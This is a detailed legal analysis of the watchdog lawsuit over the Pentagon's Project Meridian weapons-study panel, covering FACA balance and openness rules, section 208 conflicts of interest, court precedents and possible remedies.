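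Public discussion of Project Meridian often treats the two laws as one. According to Common Dreams, Donald Sherman of CREW said that FACA sets "clear requirements about transparency and avoiding conflicts of interest". But FACA's balance requirement applies to the whole group, while a conflict of interest involves one person and a particular decision. A panel of retired generals could be badly unbalanced even if none of them owned shares. An executive on a well-balanced panel could still break the criminal law by advising on their own company's contract.

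The watchdogs are suing only under FACA, and the Justice Department enforces section 208, so Judge Jackson could rule against the Pentagon without finding that any member has an illegal conflict.

### What FACA says about balance and influence

Under section 1004 of title 5, the members' points of view must be "fairly balanced", and so must the membership in light of the work it has to do. The test therefore concerns members' opinions rather than their sources of income, and the right mix depends on the committee's job.

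The same section requires "appropriate" steps to ensure that a committee's advice is not "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest", as the Center for Biological Diversity quotes it in its DOGE complaint. The "appointing authority" here would be Hegseth. Congress was worried about advisers who tell an official what he wants to hear, as well as those who have something to sell him.

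A House committee gave an example of what it wanted the 1972 Act to prevent. Officials planning a national survey of industrial waste had discussed the questionnaire with business representatives, with no conservation or consumer groups present. But a Senate committee wrote that an advisory committee's members should represent the people with a direct interest in its work. On that view, weapons makers have a good claim to some of the seats on a panel about future weapons, as long as people with other views also serve.

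### Three judges, three answers

The leading decision is *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Department of Agriculture had set up a committee to recommend standards for microbes in food. Six of its 18 members worked for food companies, two for food research firms and two for universities, and the other eight were federal or state officials. Public Citizen and several other groups sued because no member came from a consumer organisation.

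Judge Daniel Friedman thought the committee was balanced. He wrote that FACA gives no group a right to a seat, and that the official who appoints a committee has wide discretion over how to balance it. In his view, this committee could be balanced without a consumer advocate because its work was highly technical. He also thought that two of the officials could speak for consumers, and he noted that the department had since appointed one of the plaintiffs' nominees.

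Judge Laurence Silberman, who later wrote the laboratory-animal decision, thought courts should not decide the question. He argued that the possible points of view on any subject are almost endless, and that choosing which ones deserve representation is a political decision. Since everyone consumes food, he saw no legal reason to treat Public Citizen as a better representative of consumers than anyone else. He also doubted that people always share their employers' interests, since some large corporations campaign for more regulation.

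Judge Harry Edwards thought the committee broke the law. He argued that judges don't need to examine each member's opinions, because Congress had accepted that they could infer a person's viewpoint from their job and background. None of the members had a background in consumer advocacy. He thought the officials did not make up for this absence, because Congress wanted people who were independent of both industry and government.

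Public Citizen lost by two votes to one, but two of the three judges treated balance as something a court can assess. Silberman's objection is strongest when a committee includes several views and somebody wants one more. It is weaker when officials have left out every view but one, because a judge can recognise that without deciding exactly who deserves a seat.

Edwards also described two earlier cases in which the balance required depended on the committee's task. In 1983 the appeals court accepted a group made up entirely of business leaders, because its job was to apply business expertise to the government's costs. When the case went back to the trial court, the judge found that the group had strayed into policy on federal food benefits, and that it was unbalanced for that task because nobody on it represented the recipients. In 1988 another judge held that a commission on privatisation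 did not need a critic of privatisation, because its main job was to identify which government activities belonged in the private sector, not to decide whether privatisation was a good idea.

### Later rulings

Plaintiffs won their clearest recent victory in October 2020, in *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Attorney General William Barr had appointed 18 people, all current or former law enforcement officials, to a commission on improving policing. The plaintiff, a civil rights organisation that had worked on police reform for decades, had written to ask for members with other backgrounds. The commission's leaders replied without addressing the request.

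Judge John Bates held that courts can enforce the balance requirement, at least in extreme cases. He also drew guidance from the GSA's rules at the time, under which agencies were to consider a committee's mission, the economic and social effects of its advice, and the need for divergent views. He wrote that he was "hard pressed to think of a starker example" of a committee that violated the requirement. The government had not argued that the commission was balanced, so the decision is less useful for judging a closer case.

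Federal appeals courts in Boston, New Orleans and Denver have also held that judges can review a committee's balance. The main exception is *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (Smith, 2008), which the appeals court in San Francisco limited to committees under a particular trade law. But Bates acknowledged that a few judges on his court had sided with Silberman. Judge Jackson, who sits on the same court, is not bound by her colleagues' decisions. Bates's reading of the 1989 case seems right, however, because Friedman could not have found the committee balanced without applying some standard.

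Judges in Massachusetts have ruled against the Trump administration in two FACA cases this year. In January, one held that the Energy Department had unlawfully set up its Climate Working Group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). The plaintiffs' complaints included the group's balance. The ruling may not help the watchdogs much on that question, because the department had already conceded that it violated FACA, according to a brief by the Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists (2026).

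The other case concerned the government's vaccine advisory committee, after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members and chose replacements. In March a judge found that medical groups were likely to prove that the new committee was not fairly balanced, as the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026) explains. The judge called the new members "distinctly unqualified" and blocked 13 from serving, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). At a hearing on 6 October, appeals judges questioned whether the order had explained its legal basis for blocking them.

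The vaccine case shows that a judge may look closely at a cabinet secretary's choices even when the subject is technical. But the watchdogs can't easily make the same argument about expertise, since Musk and Luckey run companies that build the kinds of technology the panel is studying. The watchdogs have to argue instead that the panel lacks other kinds of expertise.

### Whether this panel is balanced

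Meridian's panel looks closer to Barr's commission than to the food committee. A third of the food committee worked for the industry, while the watchdogs say most of Meridian's members have a substantial financial interest in its advice.

The Pentagon could use Silberman's argument that people in business don't all think alike, but the panel's members largely agree on relying more on autonomous technology, as Digi24 reported.

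The Pentagon could also reply that Gingrich and the former officers balance the executives. CREW, Public Citizen and POGO anticipate this in their complaint, saying that members without a direct stake are "dedicated to aggressive military action". The policing case also suggests that varied backgrounds may not be enough. Barr had said he wanted law enforcement officials "from a variety of backgrounds", but this did not help him because no member represented the communities they policed. Similarly, a retired general and a software executive may disagree about a great deal, but neither may have spent a career checking whether weapons are worth their cost.

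The complaint's wording is a weakness, though, because "dedicated to aggressive military action" describes what people believe, and Edwards thought judges should look at jobs and backgrounds instead. Bates suggested in a footnote that Edwards might have rejected an argument based on the police commissioners' public statements. The watchdogs would do better to list the professions missing from the panel, such as independent weapons testers.

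The Pentagon's best defence against the claim that the panel lacks balance is probably to describe its task narrowly, citing Hegseth's statement that it would not develop strategy or policy. A panel that only compares sensors for tracking missiles resembles the privatisation commission, which did not need a critic. But if the panel recommends letting weapons select targets with less human control, it is advising on policy, much as the business leaders did in 1983. Judge Jackson will have to assess the task mainly from Hegseth's memorandum unless she orders the Pentagon to produce the panel's drafts.

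The Pentagon could also easily weaken the claim by appointing an independent expert, as POGO asked in October. Friedman gave weight to a single appointment of this kind, and Edwards would have let the trial court consider whether such an appointment solved the problem. But one new member would not fix the alleged lack of a charter or open the meetings.

Courts have said less about inappropriate influence. Friedman rejected that claim in the food case because only six of the 18 members worked for the industry, an argument that would be hard to make about Meridian. Silberman thought the provision was about outside pressure on an existing committee, not who its members are. Bates held that a court can at least check whether an agency has adopted any safeguards. Hegseth's memorandum is only a page long, according to WXXI News, and has little room for safeguards, so the Pentagon would probably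 rely on those it says MITRE applies.

### What section 208 forbids

Section 208 applies to employees of the executive branch, including temporary ones. It forbids them to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that they know affects their financial interests. Giving advice counts as taking part. The ban also covers the interests of an employee's spouse, minor children and outside employer, so Luckey's job at Anduril would matter even if he owned no shares. An offender can go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the violation was wilful.

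The hardest question in applying the law is whether Meridian's work involves any "particular matter." Federal ethics regulations define the term as a matter focused on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable group of them. A contract qualifies, as do safety standards for trucks, because they affect one industry, but a change to how all businesses calculate depreciation for tax does not. The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the panel member's finances, which excludes gains that depend on a long chain of uncertain events.

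The law would cover advice to extend a particular SpaceX contract, but almost certainly not a discussion of how robots might change infantry tactics by 2045. Cases between these are harder, such as a recommendation to buy many more low-orbit satellites. Only a few companies could build them, so this could well be a particular matter, but defence lawyers could argue that any profit would depend on too many later decisions by the Pentagon and Congress. Hegseth asked for "actionable" proposals, and the more specific the panel makes them, the more likely section 208 is to apply.

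Richard Painter, the former White House ethics lawyer, has interpreted the law broadly in defence cases. POGO's *Gold Rush* describes an official whose wife had owned at least $2 million of stock in the software company Palantir. Painter said the official would have to stay out of Golden Dome, any other defence contract that could involve Palantir, and regulations for defence contractors in general. If Musk had to follow the same advice, he could contribute little on satellites, military communications or AI.

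Outsiders would struggle to enforce such limits in court. Cigarette makers sued the FDA, alleging that three of the 12 members of a committee on menthol cigarettes had conflicts of interest. In 2016 the appeals court in Washington held that the companies lacked standing, because the committee's report might never lead to action against them. A drone maker that feared losing business because of Meridian's advice would probably face the same objection.

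### How waivers work

An employee covered by section 208 can avoid breaking it by selling the investment or stepping aside from the matter. The law also provides for exceptions:

- The official who appointed the employee can grant a written waiver in advance, after finding that the interest is too small to affect the employee's integrity.
- The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules for the executive branch, can exempt whole categories of minor interests, such as small shareholdings.
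- For a temporary employee on a FACA committee, the appointing official can certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the possible conflict.

The last exception would suit Musk and Luckey best. The Pentagon could not plausibly call Musk's stake in SpaceX insubstantial, but Hegseth might believe that the department needs Musk's advice more than it needs to avoid the conflict. However, this waiver is available only for members of an advisory committee as FACA defines it, so using it would undermine the Pentagon's defence that the panel is just a group of people whom MITRE consults. Without the waiver, the Pentagon would have to find that Musk's and Luckey's interests were insubstantial, or keep both men out of any matter that section 208 covers.

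An agency must give a copy of an individual waiver to any member of the public who requests it, but can remove confidential information. The watchdogs could therefore request any waivers for the co-leads before the court decides whether FACA applies.

### What status Musk and Luckey might have

Musk and Luckey are unlikely to be ordinary full-time employees, since they still run their companies. The table shows the other main possibilities.

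| Status | Does section 208 apply? | Main limits on Musk and Luckey |
|---|---|---|
| Special government employee | Yes, even if unpaid | They must step aside from particular matters that affect their interests, unless they have a waiver |
| Representative of an industry | No | Few, because a representative's job is to speak for an outside interest |
| Contractor or subcontractor | No | The terms of the contract and federal purchasing rules |
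| Outside expert whom MITRE consults | No | Whatever they have agreed with MITRE |

Special government employee status would fit the 120-day study, since such advisers can serve for up to 130 days a year, according to Washington Technology's *Musk's role as ‘special government employee’ raises ethics questions* (2025). They don't have to sell their businesses, as Michigan Public (2025) explained when Musk held this status at DOGE. They usually have to disclose their finances to the agency, but the public often can't see the forms.

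Musk's time at DOGE suggests that this status would not end the argument. The White House said he had followed the law, according to The Washington Times (2025). *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), from the office of Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren, argues that some of his actions may have violated the ban on taking part in matters that affect one's own finances, but accepts that not everything it lists was illegal.

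Representatives are members whom an agency appoints to speak for an outside group, such as an industry or a trade union. The government expects them to be partial, so section 208 doesn't cover them. But Hegseth presented the co-leads as experts who would lead a study, not as spokesmen for satellite and drone makers. In 2004 the GAO criticised agencies that wanted experts' independent judgement but appointed them as representatives, because this let the experts avoid the conflict rules. Calling Musk and Luckey representatives would also make the balance problem more obvious, since the Pentagon would then need to explain why other interests had no representatives.

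If the two men are contractors, the purchasing rules could still restrict their companies. A company that helps write the specification for a product generally may not compete to supply it. This rule protects competition when the advice is detailed, but a general recommendation to buy more drones would probably not count as a specification.

They may also have no formal role in the government. Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy originally planned to run DOGE as "outside volunteers", which would have exempted them from the conflict-of-interest law for government employees, as MS NOW's *Why we 'Democracy Defenders' are demanding information about DOGE* pointed out. A similar arrangement would be the simplest for Meridian and would fit the Pentagon's account of MITRE's role. It would also leave MITRE's unpublished safeguards as the main protection against self-interest.

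However, the Pentagon does not have the only say in who counts as a special government employee. In 1977 the Justice Department advised that someone who informally advises a president is not necessarily an employee, but may become one by taking responsibility for coordinating the government's work on an issue. Musk and Luckey may therefore be special government employees in practice, even without a formal appointment, if they direct the work of Pentagon staff, but they probably are not if they only attend discussions that MITRE organises.

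Even if section 208 applies, it is less strict than the rules some administrations have set for themselves. Painter told WXXI News that under George W. Bush, the White House made everyone who joined the Pentagon sell their defence stocks. The same rule would require Musk and Luckey to sell their stakes in SpaceX and Anduril to take part in a four-month study, and both would probably refuse.

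## How much of a study of future weapons may be kept secret

If FACA covers the Project Meridian panel, the Pentagon can still close many of its meetings to the public, but it must announce the date in advance, give a legal reason in writing for the closure, and keep minutes even when members discuss classified matters. The watchdogs allege that it has published no notices and given no reasons, and Judge Jackson has called the panel's activities "entirely opaque", according to IBTimes UK. The Pentagon does follow this procedure for other advisers. In May 2026 it gave public notice of a three-day closed meeting of a board that works on much the same subjects as Meridian.

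### What the public would be able to see

Section 1009 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), contains FACA's rules on meetings and records. Every meeting is open unless officials lawfully close it. The agency must announce each meeting in the Federal Register, and anyone interested may attend, speak or send in a statement, within reasonable limits that the GSA sets.

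The GSA's current rules, in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), require at least seven days' notice of a meeting, including its time, place, purpose and a summary of the agenda. The Pentagon would normally have had to publish notice of the full board's 1 October meeting by 24 September, six days before Hegseth signed the memorandum.

The notice period used to be 15 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. The GSA shortened it in December 2025, when it rewrote its rules to fit the Trump administration's deregulation programme. In *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025), the agency said it was removing requirements that no statute imposed. It kept the duties to announce closed meetings, justify them in writing and take minutes, which makes those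 duties harder to dismiss as red tape that the administration had not yet cut.

The minutes must record who was present, what they discussed and what they concluded, and include copies of any reports the committee received or approved. The chair must certify the minutes within 90 days, which would be by 30 December for the 1 October meeting. The attendance list would have to include visitors such as Senator Tom Cotton, who reportedly joined one of the panel's meetings.

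The public can also inspect the committee's working papers, drafts, studies and agendas. Officials may withhold documents that are exempt under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), such as classified ones, but they can't make people file a FOIA request and wait for an answer. This is meant to let outsiders follow the work while it is going on.

In an earlier case, government lawyers argued that the right of access does not extend to "staff work", meaning documents that committee members never directly considered. The judge did not decide whether that exception exists. If it does, much of MITRE's internal analysis for Meridian could stay private even if the panel's own papers became public.

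Access to the papers is also limited by time. Under section 1009, they must be available until the committee "ceases to exist", and Meridian's panel may disband soon after it reports on 28 January. The watchdogs might then have to rely more on FOIA, which covers only records that an agency controls, so there could be another dispute over papers that only MITRE holds.

### How an agency can lawfully close a meeting

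FACA borrows its grounds for closing meetings from the Government in the Sunshine Act, a 1976 law on open meetings that appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. It has ten exemptions, and three of them are the most relevant to a study of weapons:

- **Classified matters.** The information must be secret under the standards in a presidential order and must also be "in fact properly classified".
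- **Trade secrets** and confidential commercial or financial information.
- **Premature disclosure** that would be likely to significantly frustrate a proposed agency action, unless the agency has already revealed what it proposes to do.

To close a meeting, the committee's designated federal officer asks the agency head for permission and cites the exemption. If the agency head agrees, an official issues a written determination with the reasons, and anyone may ask for a copy. These steps must come before the agency publishes its notice of the meeting, because the notice must include the reason for the closure. The exemptions apply to portions of a meeting, so an hour-long classified briefing does not justify closing a whole day of discussion.

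The table compares these duties with what the watchdogs say about Meridian.

| Duty | Open meeting | Closed meeting | What the watchdogs allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice in the Federal Register | At least seven days ahead | The same, with the exemption named | The Pentagon published none |
| Written reasons for closing | Not needed | Yes, available on request | The Pentagon gave none |
| Public attendance | Yes | No | Every meeting so far was closed |
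| Records | Public, apart from exempt material | Public, apart from exempt material | The Pentagon has published none |

A committee that meets in private must also publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. That would do little to inform the public about Meridian, which is supposed to finish in four months.

There are some further exceptions for national security, but Hegseth can't use most of them on his own. The president can waive notice of a meeting. The Director of National Intelligence can exempt one of that office's committees from FACA by finding that national security prevents it from complying. The defence secretary has no equivalent power. He could shorten the seven days' notice in exceptional circumstances, but he would have to explain why in the notice. Nobody has reported that President Trump waived notice for Meridian, and a waiver would not remove the duties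 to justify closing the meetings and to keep minutes.

### How the Pentagon's other boards work

Until this year the Pentagon had three well-known boards of outside advisers that operated under FACA. The Defense Science Board dealt with technical problems, the Defense Policy Board with strategy, and the Defense Innovation Board with what the military could learn from the technology industry. The first two held most of their meetings in closed session because members often heard classified briefings, but the Pentagon announced the dates in the Federal Register.

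The innovation board did more of its work in public. In October 2019 it voted on ethical principles for military AI at an open meeting at Georgetown University, and the Pentagon adopted them in 2020. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy for speeding up the use of AI does not mention the principles. Outsiders could notice the omission because the board's advice was public.

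In April 2025, during a review of the Pentagon's advisory committees, Hegseth dismissed the members of these boards, including the Defense Policy Board. On 29 January 2026 he ordered the science and innovation boards, but not the policy board, to merge into a new Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The War Department (2026) said the change would help to end an "alphabet-soup era of indecisive overlapping groups". Emil Michael, who now oversees Meridian, formed the new board, according to Air University's *This Week in DOW*.

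The merged board still follows FACA's procedure for meetings. In *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), the Department of Defense announced a closed meeting of the board in Huntsville, Alabama, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. each day from 12 to 14 May. The notice also named the designated federal officer and gave a phone number. These details would have given little help to a foreign intelligence service, but a journalist could have used them to request the written reasons for closing the meeting or, later, the minutes.

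This board's work also overlaps with Meridian's. Its job is to assess the strategic value of new science and technology and to help apply innovations to national defence quickly, according to George Washington University's *EEM Grad Tom Mooney Appointed to the Newly Established Science, Technology* (2026). Under the GSA's rules, an agency that wants a new committee must explain why an existing one can't give the same advice. The Pentagon could reasonably answer that it wanted a different group of people and a faster result. It would have more trouble arguing that FACA's procedures are unworkable for such a sensitive subject, because the same undersecretary has a board that uses them.

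### The commission on artificial intelligence

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, is the best test of how openness works in practice. For its first year, it held all its full meetings and working groups in private. In one six-month period it met more than a dozen times and received over 100 briefings, according to figures from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group, cited in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Levine 2020).

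EPIC began asking for access in February 2019 and sued that September. Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order the immediate release of records, because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause it irreparable harm. In December he ruled that the commission was subject to FOIA, and in March 2020 the court ordered it to process 800 pages a month.

The commission still argued that it did not have to open its meetings. Its lawyers said a body covered by FOIA could not also be an advisory committee under FACA, and that its members fell within the exemption for permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden rejected both arguments in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He saw no conflict between a law requiring a body to hand over existing records on request and one requiring it to announce future meetings. He wrote that the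 members were temporary employees because Congress had set up the commission as a temporary organisation.

He also relied on the lack of a FACA exemption for the AI commission. The law that created the commission expressly exempted a different body, on cybersecurity, but not the commission itself, although AI's military uses were plainly a national security matter.

McFadden ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. The commission held its first public meeting seven weeks later, on 20 July 2020, and posted a recording and the meeting materials, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). Broadband Breakfast's *Bureau Of Cyberspace Security And Emerging Technology* (2020) reported that the members voted unanimously for a set of recommendations to Congress. The commission approved its final report at another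 public meeting on 1 March 2021, the day the report was due.

EPIC also obtained thousands of pages of records, many of them through the earlier FOIA ruling. The records included Schmidt's emails and showed that his ethics disclosure form was 38 pages long, though such forms rarely exceed a dozen. The form matters because he invested in AI while he was chairman.

Commissioners had received both classified and unclassified briefings. FACA lets an agency withhold properly classified records and close the sessions that deal with them, and McFadden's order left those exemptions in place.

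Openness had less effect on the commission's conclusions. EPIC asked in its comments for binding legal limits on AI, but the final report did not propose any, nor did it endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. The unanimous vote at the first public meeting suggests that members had already settled most of their differences in private.

The EPIC case is a better guide to what FACA would change at Meridian than to whether FACA applies. Congress created the AI commission, so nobody could dispute that the government had established it, whereas the Pentagon can argue that MITRE established Meridian. The watchdogs have one procedural advantage over EPIC because they are suing the Pentagon itself, which is certainly an agency under the APA. McFadden dismissed EPIC's APA claims because the commission could not make binding decisions and so did not count as an agency under that law. EPIC had to win through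 mandamus, an order that makes an official perform a clear legal duty.

EPIC waited just over eight months for its FACA ruling. At that pace, the watchdogs would get a ruling in July 2027, more than five months after Meridian's report is due.

### What Meridian could keep secret

Hegseth announced that the project's first meeting would be held in a secure room, which Hindustan Times (2026) called a "sensitive, compartmented information facility". Officials use such rooms to discuss highly classified intelligence without being overheard. But holding a meeting in one does not justify closing it to the public under FACA, because the exemption depends on what people discuss.

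Much of what the panel needs to discuss can probably be kept secret. The Pentagon could lawfully close a briefing on how well American air defences stop drones, on intelligence about Chinese weapons or on a service's secret research. It would find it harder to justify closing a general discussion of how far soldiers should rely on machines that choose their own targets, which experts often debate at public conferences.

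The Pentagon has already accepted that some of the subject can be public, because it promised an unclassified report alongside the classified annexes. So the panel could, for example, hear secret briefings in the morning and discuss the draft public report in an open session in the afternoon.

Classified and unclassified discussion are hard to separate in practice. A member who has just learned from a classified briefing that a type of drone fails in bad weather can't easily talk about drones in public without revealing some of what they learned. A judge would therefore probably accept closing many of the working sessions, provided the Pentagon explained why. The final discussion of the unclassified report would be the hardest to keep private.

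The exemption for trade secrets could cover an executive's presentation on an unreleased product. It is less likely to apply if competitors hear the presentation, unless they have promised to keep it confidential. It would not cover Musk's opinion that the military should buy more satellites, because an opinion about policy isn't a trade secret.

The Pentagon could also use two gaps in the GSA's rules. Members may meet without notice to gather information or analyse facts, as long as they do not deliberate. Officials could say that the first sessions were only briefings, though that would be hard to check without minutes. A subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee can also generally meet in private. Meridian's panel could divide into small groups on robotics or lasers, and only the full panel's deliberations on their proposals would need a properly announced meeting. If the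 panel adopted a group's advice without further discussion, that group's meetings would have to follow the rules on openness.

### What openness would cost and what it would yield

The Pentagon has a serious security argument for secrecy. According to El Cronista, Hegseth asked the group to find gaps in what the military can do, and a list of those gaps would help an enemy. Remarks that are harmless individually can also reveal a gap when combined. If several open sessions dealt with defending ports against underwater drones, a foreign analyst might conclude that American ports were vulnerable to them. These risks are a good reason to close sessions and keep agendas vague, but a weaker reason not to announce meetings at all, since Hegseth himself announced the project and its subjects.

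An executive may also be more willing to admit that a prototype failed if no reporter or investor is listening, and the Pentagon needs to hear about failures. But the panel may include the executive's competitors, which would be a reason to be guarded even in a closed meeting.

Complying with FACA would also take time. The GSA's rules call for seven days between the notice that creates a committee and the filing of its charter, and then seven days' notice of a meeting. If these periods ran one after the other, they would take up 14 of Meridian's 120 days, and consulting the GSA would add to that. The delay matters in a short study, but the Pentagon could have avoided most of it by starting the paperwork before Hegseth's speech. The AI commission still met its deadline after the court opened its meetings, though it had much longer to do its work.

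The main benefit to the watchdogs would be finding out who recommended what. A 30-page report is unlikely to show whether a proposal for more satellites came from Musk, a retired general or MITRE's analysts. Minutes and drafts could, and members of Congress could consider that before voting on the money. The records might also show whether Musk and Luckey left the room when the panel discussed their companies' products, which would help the Pentagon if its safeguards are working.

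Open sessions would also help companies without a seat on the panel, by reducing the members' head start in learning what the Pentagon wants. Outside engineers could point out mistakes before the report was final.

How much the public would learn depends on how many sessions the Pentagon closed. If it closed all of them, the public would not hear the arguments about drones or satellites, though a court might find that excessive. The minutes would still have to record who attended, which the Pentagon has not made public.

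## What the court has ordered and what it could still do

Judge Jackson has ordered the Pentagon to keep Project Meridian's records. She has not decided whether the watchdogs may see them, whether FACA covers the panel or whether anyone broke the law. If she rules for the watchdogs before 28 January 2027, she could stop the panel before it reports. After that date, she would be more likely to declare that the Pentagon broke the law and order it to release records. The appeals court above her allows a ban on using a committee's advice only as a last resort.

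### The motions of 16 November

Two weeks after suing, the watchdogs asked for expedited summary judgment, a quick ruling on the law without a trial. They also asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can issue before deciding who is right. IBTimes UK reports that they wanted the injunction to preserve records, though plaintiffs often use one to stop a project while a case continues. The watchdogs seem to have left their request to halt the panel for the final ruling, so Judge Jackson has not refused to stop it temporarily.

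This choice spared the watchdogs a difficult argument. A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show that they will probably win, that waiting would do them irreparable harm, and that both the balance of hardship and the public interest favour them. Judge William Young applied that test to the Energy Department's climate working group in a ruling reproduced in FindLaw's *Order* (2025). If the watchdogs had asked for a temporary halt to a defence study, the Pentagon could have cited national security on the last two points, but keeping documents puts very little burden on it.

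### The preservation order of 23 November

Judge Jackson ruled on the request about records within a week, in a seven-page order. The Pentagon had told her that an order was unnecessary because it was already protecting the records. According to Defense Daily, she replied that its lawyers were asking her to trust them with no way to verify what they said.

She was particularly concerned about MITRE. Government lawyers said the company would keep relevant documents under its internal policies but did not show her those policies, according to RadarOnline's *Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Secretive Warfare Committee Under Fire* (2026). She also questioned whether the policies sufficiently covered MITRE's internal messages and its correspondence with officials and panel members. Without seeing the policies, she could not rule out, for example, that MITRE routinely deletes emails after a few months.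 Those emails may show who invited the panel's members and who sets its agendas, and those facts could decide whether FACA applies.

The order covers emails, text messages, drafts, notes and recordings of meetings, along with relevant submissions that the Pentagon or MITRE received.

An earlier case involving Hegseth shows why the timing of such an order matters. He and other senior officials had discussed air strikes in Yemen on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. In June 2025 Judge James Boasberg, who sits on the same court as Jackson, ordered officials to report any messages at risk of deletion. But he refused to order the government to recover messages already deleted, according to KIOS's *Federal judge declines to order Trump officials to recover deleted Signal messages* (2025). Judge Jackson issued her order 54 days after Project Meridian began, too late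 to preserve anything participants may have already deleted. There is no public evidence that they deleted anything.

She gave the Pentagon until 25 November to confirm that it had sent the order to the relevant officials, the panel's members and MITRE. News reports of the deadline did not say whether the Pentagon had met it.

Judge Jackson then denied the motion for a preliminary injunction as moot, because her order had already dealt with the request to protect the records. She therefore did not have to say whether the watchdogs were likely to win. She called the panel's activities "entirely opaque", but RadarOnline reports that she stressed she had not found a violation. That opacity would not violate FACA if the law does not cover the panel.

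### When a ruling might come

The request for summary judgment is still pending. The court's ordinary rules allow 14 days to oppose a motion and another seven to reply, which would have set deadlines of 30 November and 7 December. But judges often change these dates, especially when the government has not yet answered the complaint. No news report up to early December gave a briefing schedule or described a further ruling.

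Judge Jackson can grant summary judgment only if the two sides have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. If a Pentagon official swore that MITRE had recruited most of the panel, she might let the watchdogs question witnesses and obtain documents before ruling. That would probably take the case past January. She might also refuse to speed up the evidence-gathering. In one DOGE case, the plaintiffs asked for expedited access to evidence on 3 March 2025 and the court refused on 25 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*. The watchdogs therefore have good reason to argue that Hegseth's memorandum and speech are enough to decide the case.

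A government shutdown could also delay the lawsuit. Judge Young paused the climate case during the October 2025 shutdown, although the plaintiffs objected that staff at the agencies involved were still working, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Challenge Paused by Court During Shutdown* (2025). Defense Daily reports that Congress faces another funding deadline. If the government asked for a pause this time, the watchdogs could reply that the panel should stop work too.

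### What each remedy would achieve

The mildest remedy is a declaration that the panel is an advisory committee and that the Pentagon broke the law. It would not require anyone to do anything, but legislators could cite it when deciding how much weight to give the panel's report.

An order to release records would help CREW and Public Citizen more, since their main claimed injury is that they cannot see the records. It would also be useful at any time, although the Pentagon could withhold classified papers and the two sides might argue over which of MITRE's files count as the panel's.

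An order to halt the panel until it complied with FACA would prevent further closed meetings. MITRE is not a defendant, but under the federal rules an injunction also binds outsiders who know about it and act together with a defendant, so MITRE could not hold the same meetings on the Pentagon's behalf. It might still be able to finish the report from what the members had already said, unless the judge barred that in her order.

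The watchdogs also want Judge Jackson to set aside Hegseth's memorandum under the APA. Doing so would remove the project's formal basis, including its deadline. Courts generally review only "final" agency actions, meaning finished decisions with legal consequences, and the Pentagon could argue that ordering a study decides nothing. The watchdogs could answer that the decision to create the panel is complete, whatever the panel later recommends.

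Even if the memorandum is reviewable, Judge Jackson could leave it in place while the Pentagon corrects the problem. Under a 1993 decision of the appeals court in Washington, *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judges weigh how serious an agency's error is against the disruption that cancelling its decision would cause. A missing charter is a serious error because FACA forbids a committee to meet without one. Cancelling the memorandum would cause only modest disruption, since no weapon or military operation depends on the study yet.

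Cancelling the memorandum would not stop Hegseth from signing a new one. He could set up a proper advisory committee, or he could ask MITRE for a study and let it choose every expert. The second option would bring Meridian much closer to the contractor panels that the appeals court has exempted from FACA, so the public could have no right to observe the project even if the watchdogs win their case.

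### Forbidding the Pentagon to use the advice

A use injunction would go further than these remedies by barring the Pentagon from relying on the panel's recommendations. The leading decision in favour of such orders is *Alabama-Tombigbee Rivers Coalition v. Department of the Interior* (1994). The US Fish and Wildlife Service had asked a group of scientists for a report while it considered whether to list a rare fish, the Alabama sturgeon, as endangered. Businesses that used the rivers where the fish lived sued because the service had not followed FACA.

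The trial judge prohibited the service from publishing the report or relying on it, and the appeals court in Atlanta upheld the order. It reasoned that letting an agency keep the product of an unlawful process would defeat the purpose of the law. If the only penalty were having to hand over papers afterwards, officials would have little reason to comply in advance. Later that year the service withdrew its proposal to list the sturgeon, but it listed the fish in 2000, so the injunction did not permanently decide the issue.

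Other judges have since granted similar orders. In 2019 a federal judge in Montana barred the Interior Department from using a committee's recommendations about royalties on oil, gas and coal from public land, after finding that the department had not set up the committee properly. Many of the committee's members came from the industries that pay the royalties, which makes it a fairly close parallel to Meridian.

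The courts in Washington have been more reluctant. In *Northwest Forest Resource Council v. Espy* (1994), a timber companies' association sued over a team advising President Clinton on forests in the Pacific Northwest. The trial judge held that the team had violated FACA but refused to stop the administration from using the team's report, which became the basis for a plan that restricted logging across the region.

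Four years later the appeals court in Washington decided *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Pena*, which Judge Jackson must follow. A trial judge had barred the Energy Department from using a National Academy of Sciences committee's review of a giant laser for fusion research. The appeals court threw out the order because the plaintiffs had not shown that it would remedy their own injury, and it described use injunctions as a last resort. In *Cargill v. United States* (1999), the appeals court in New Orleans also refused to grant a use injunction. Mining companies had objected to how the government reviewed a study of diesel fumes, and the judges thought such an injunction was appropriate only if FACA would otherwise be meaningless.

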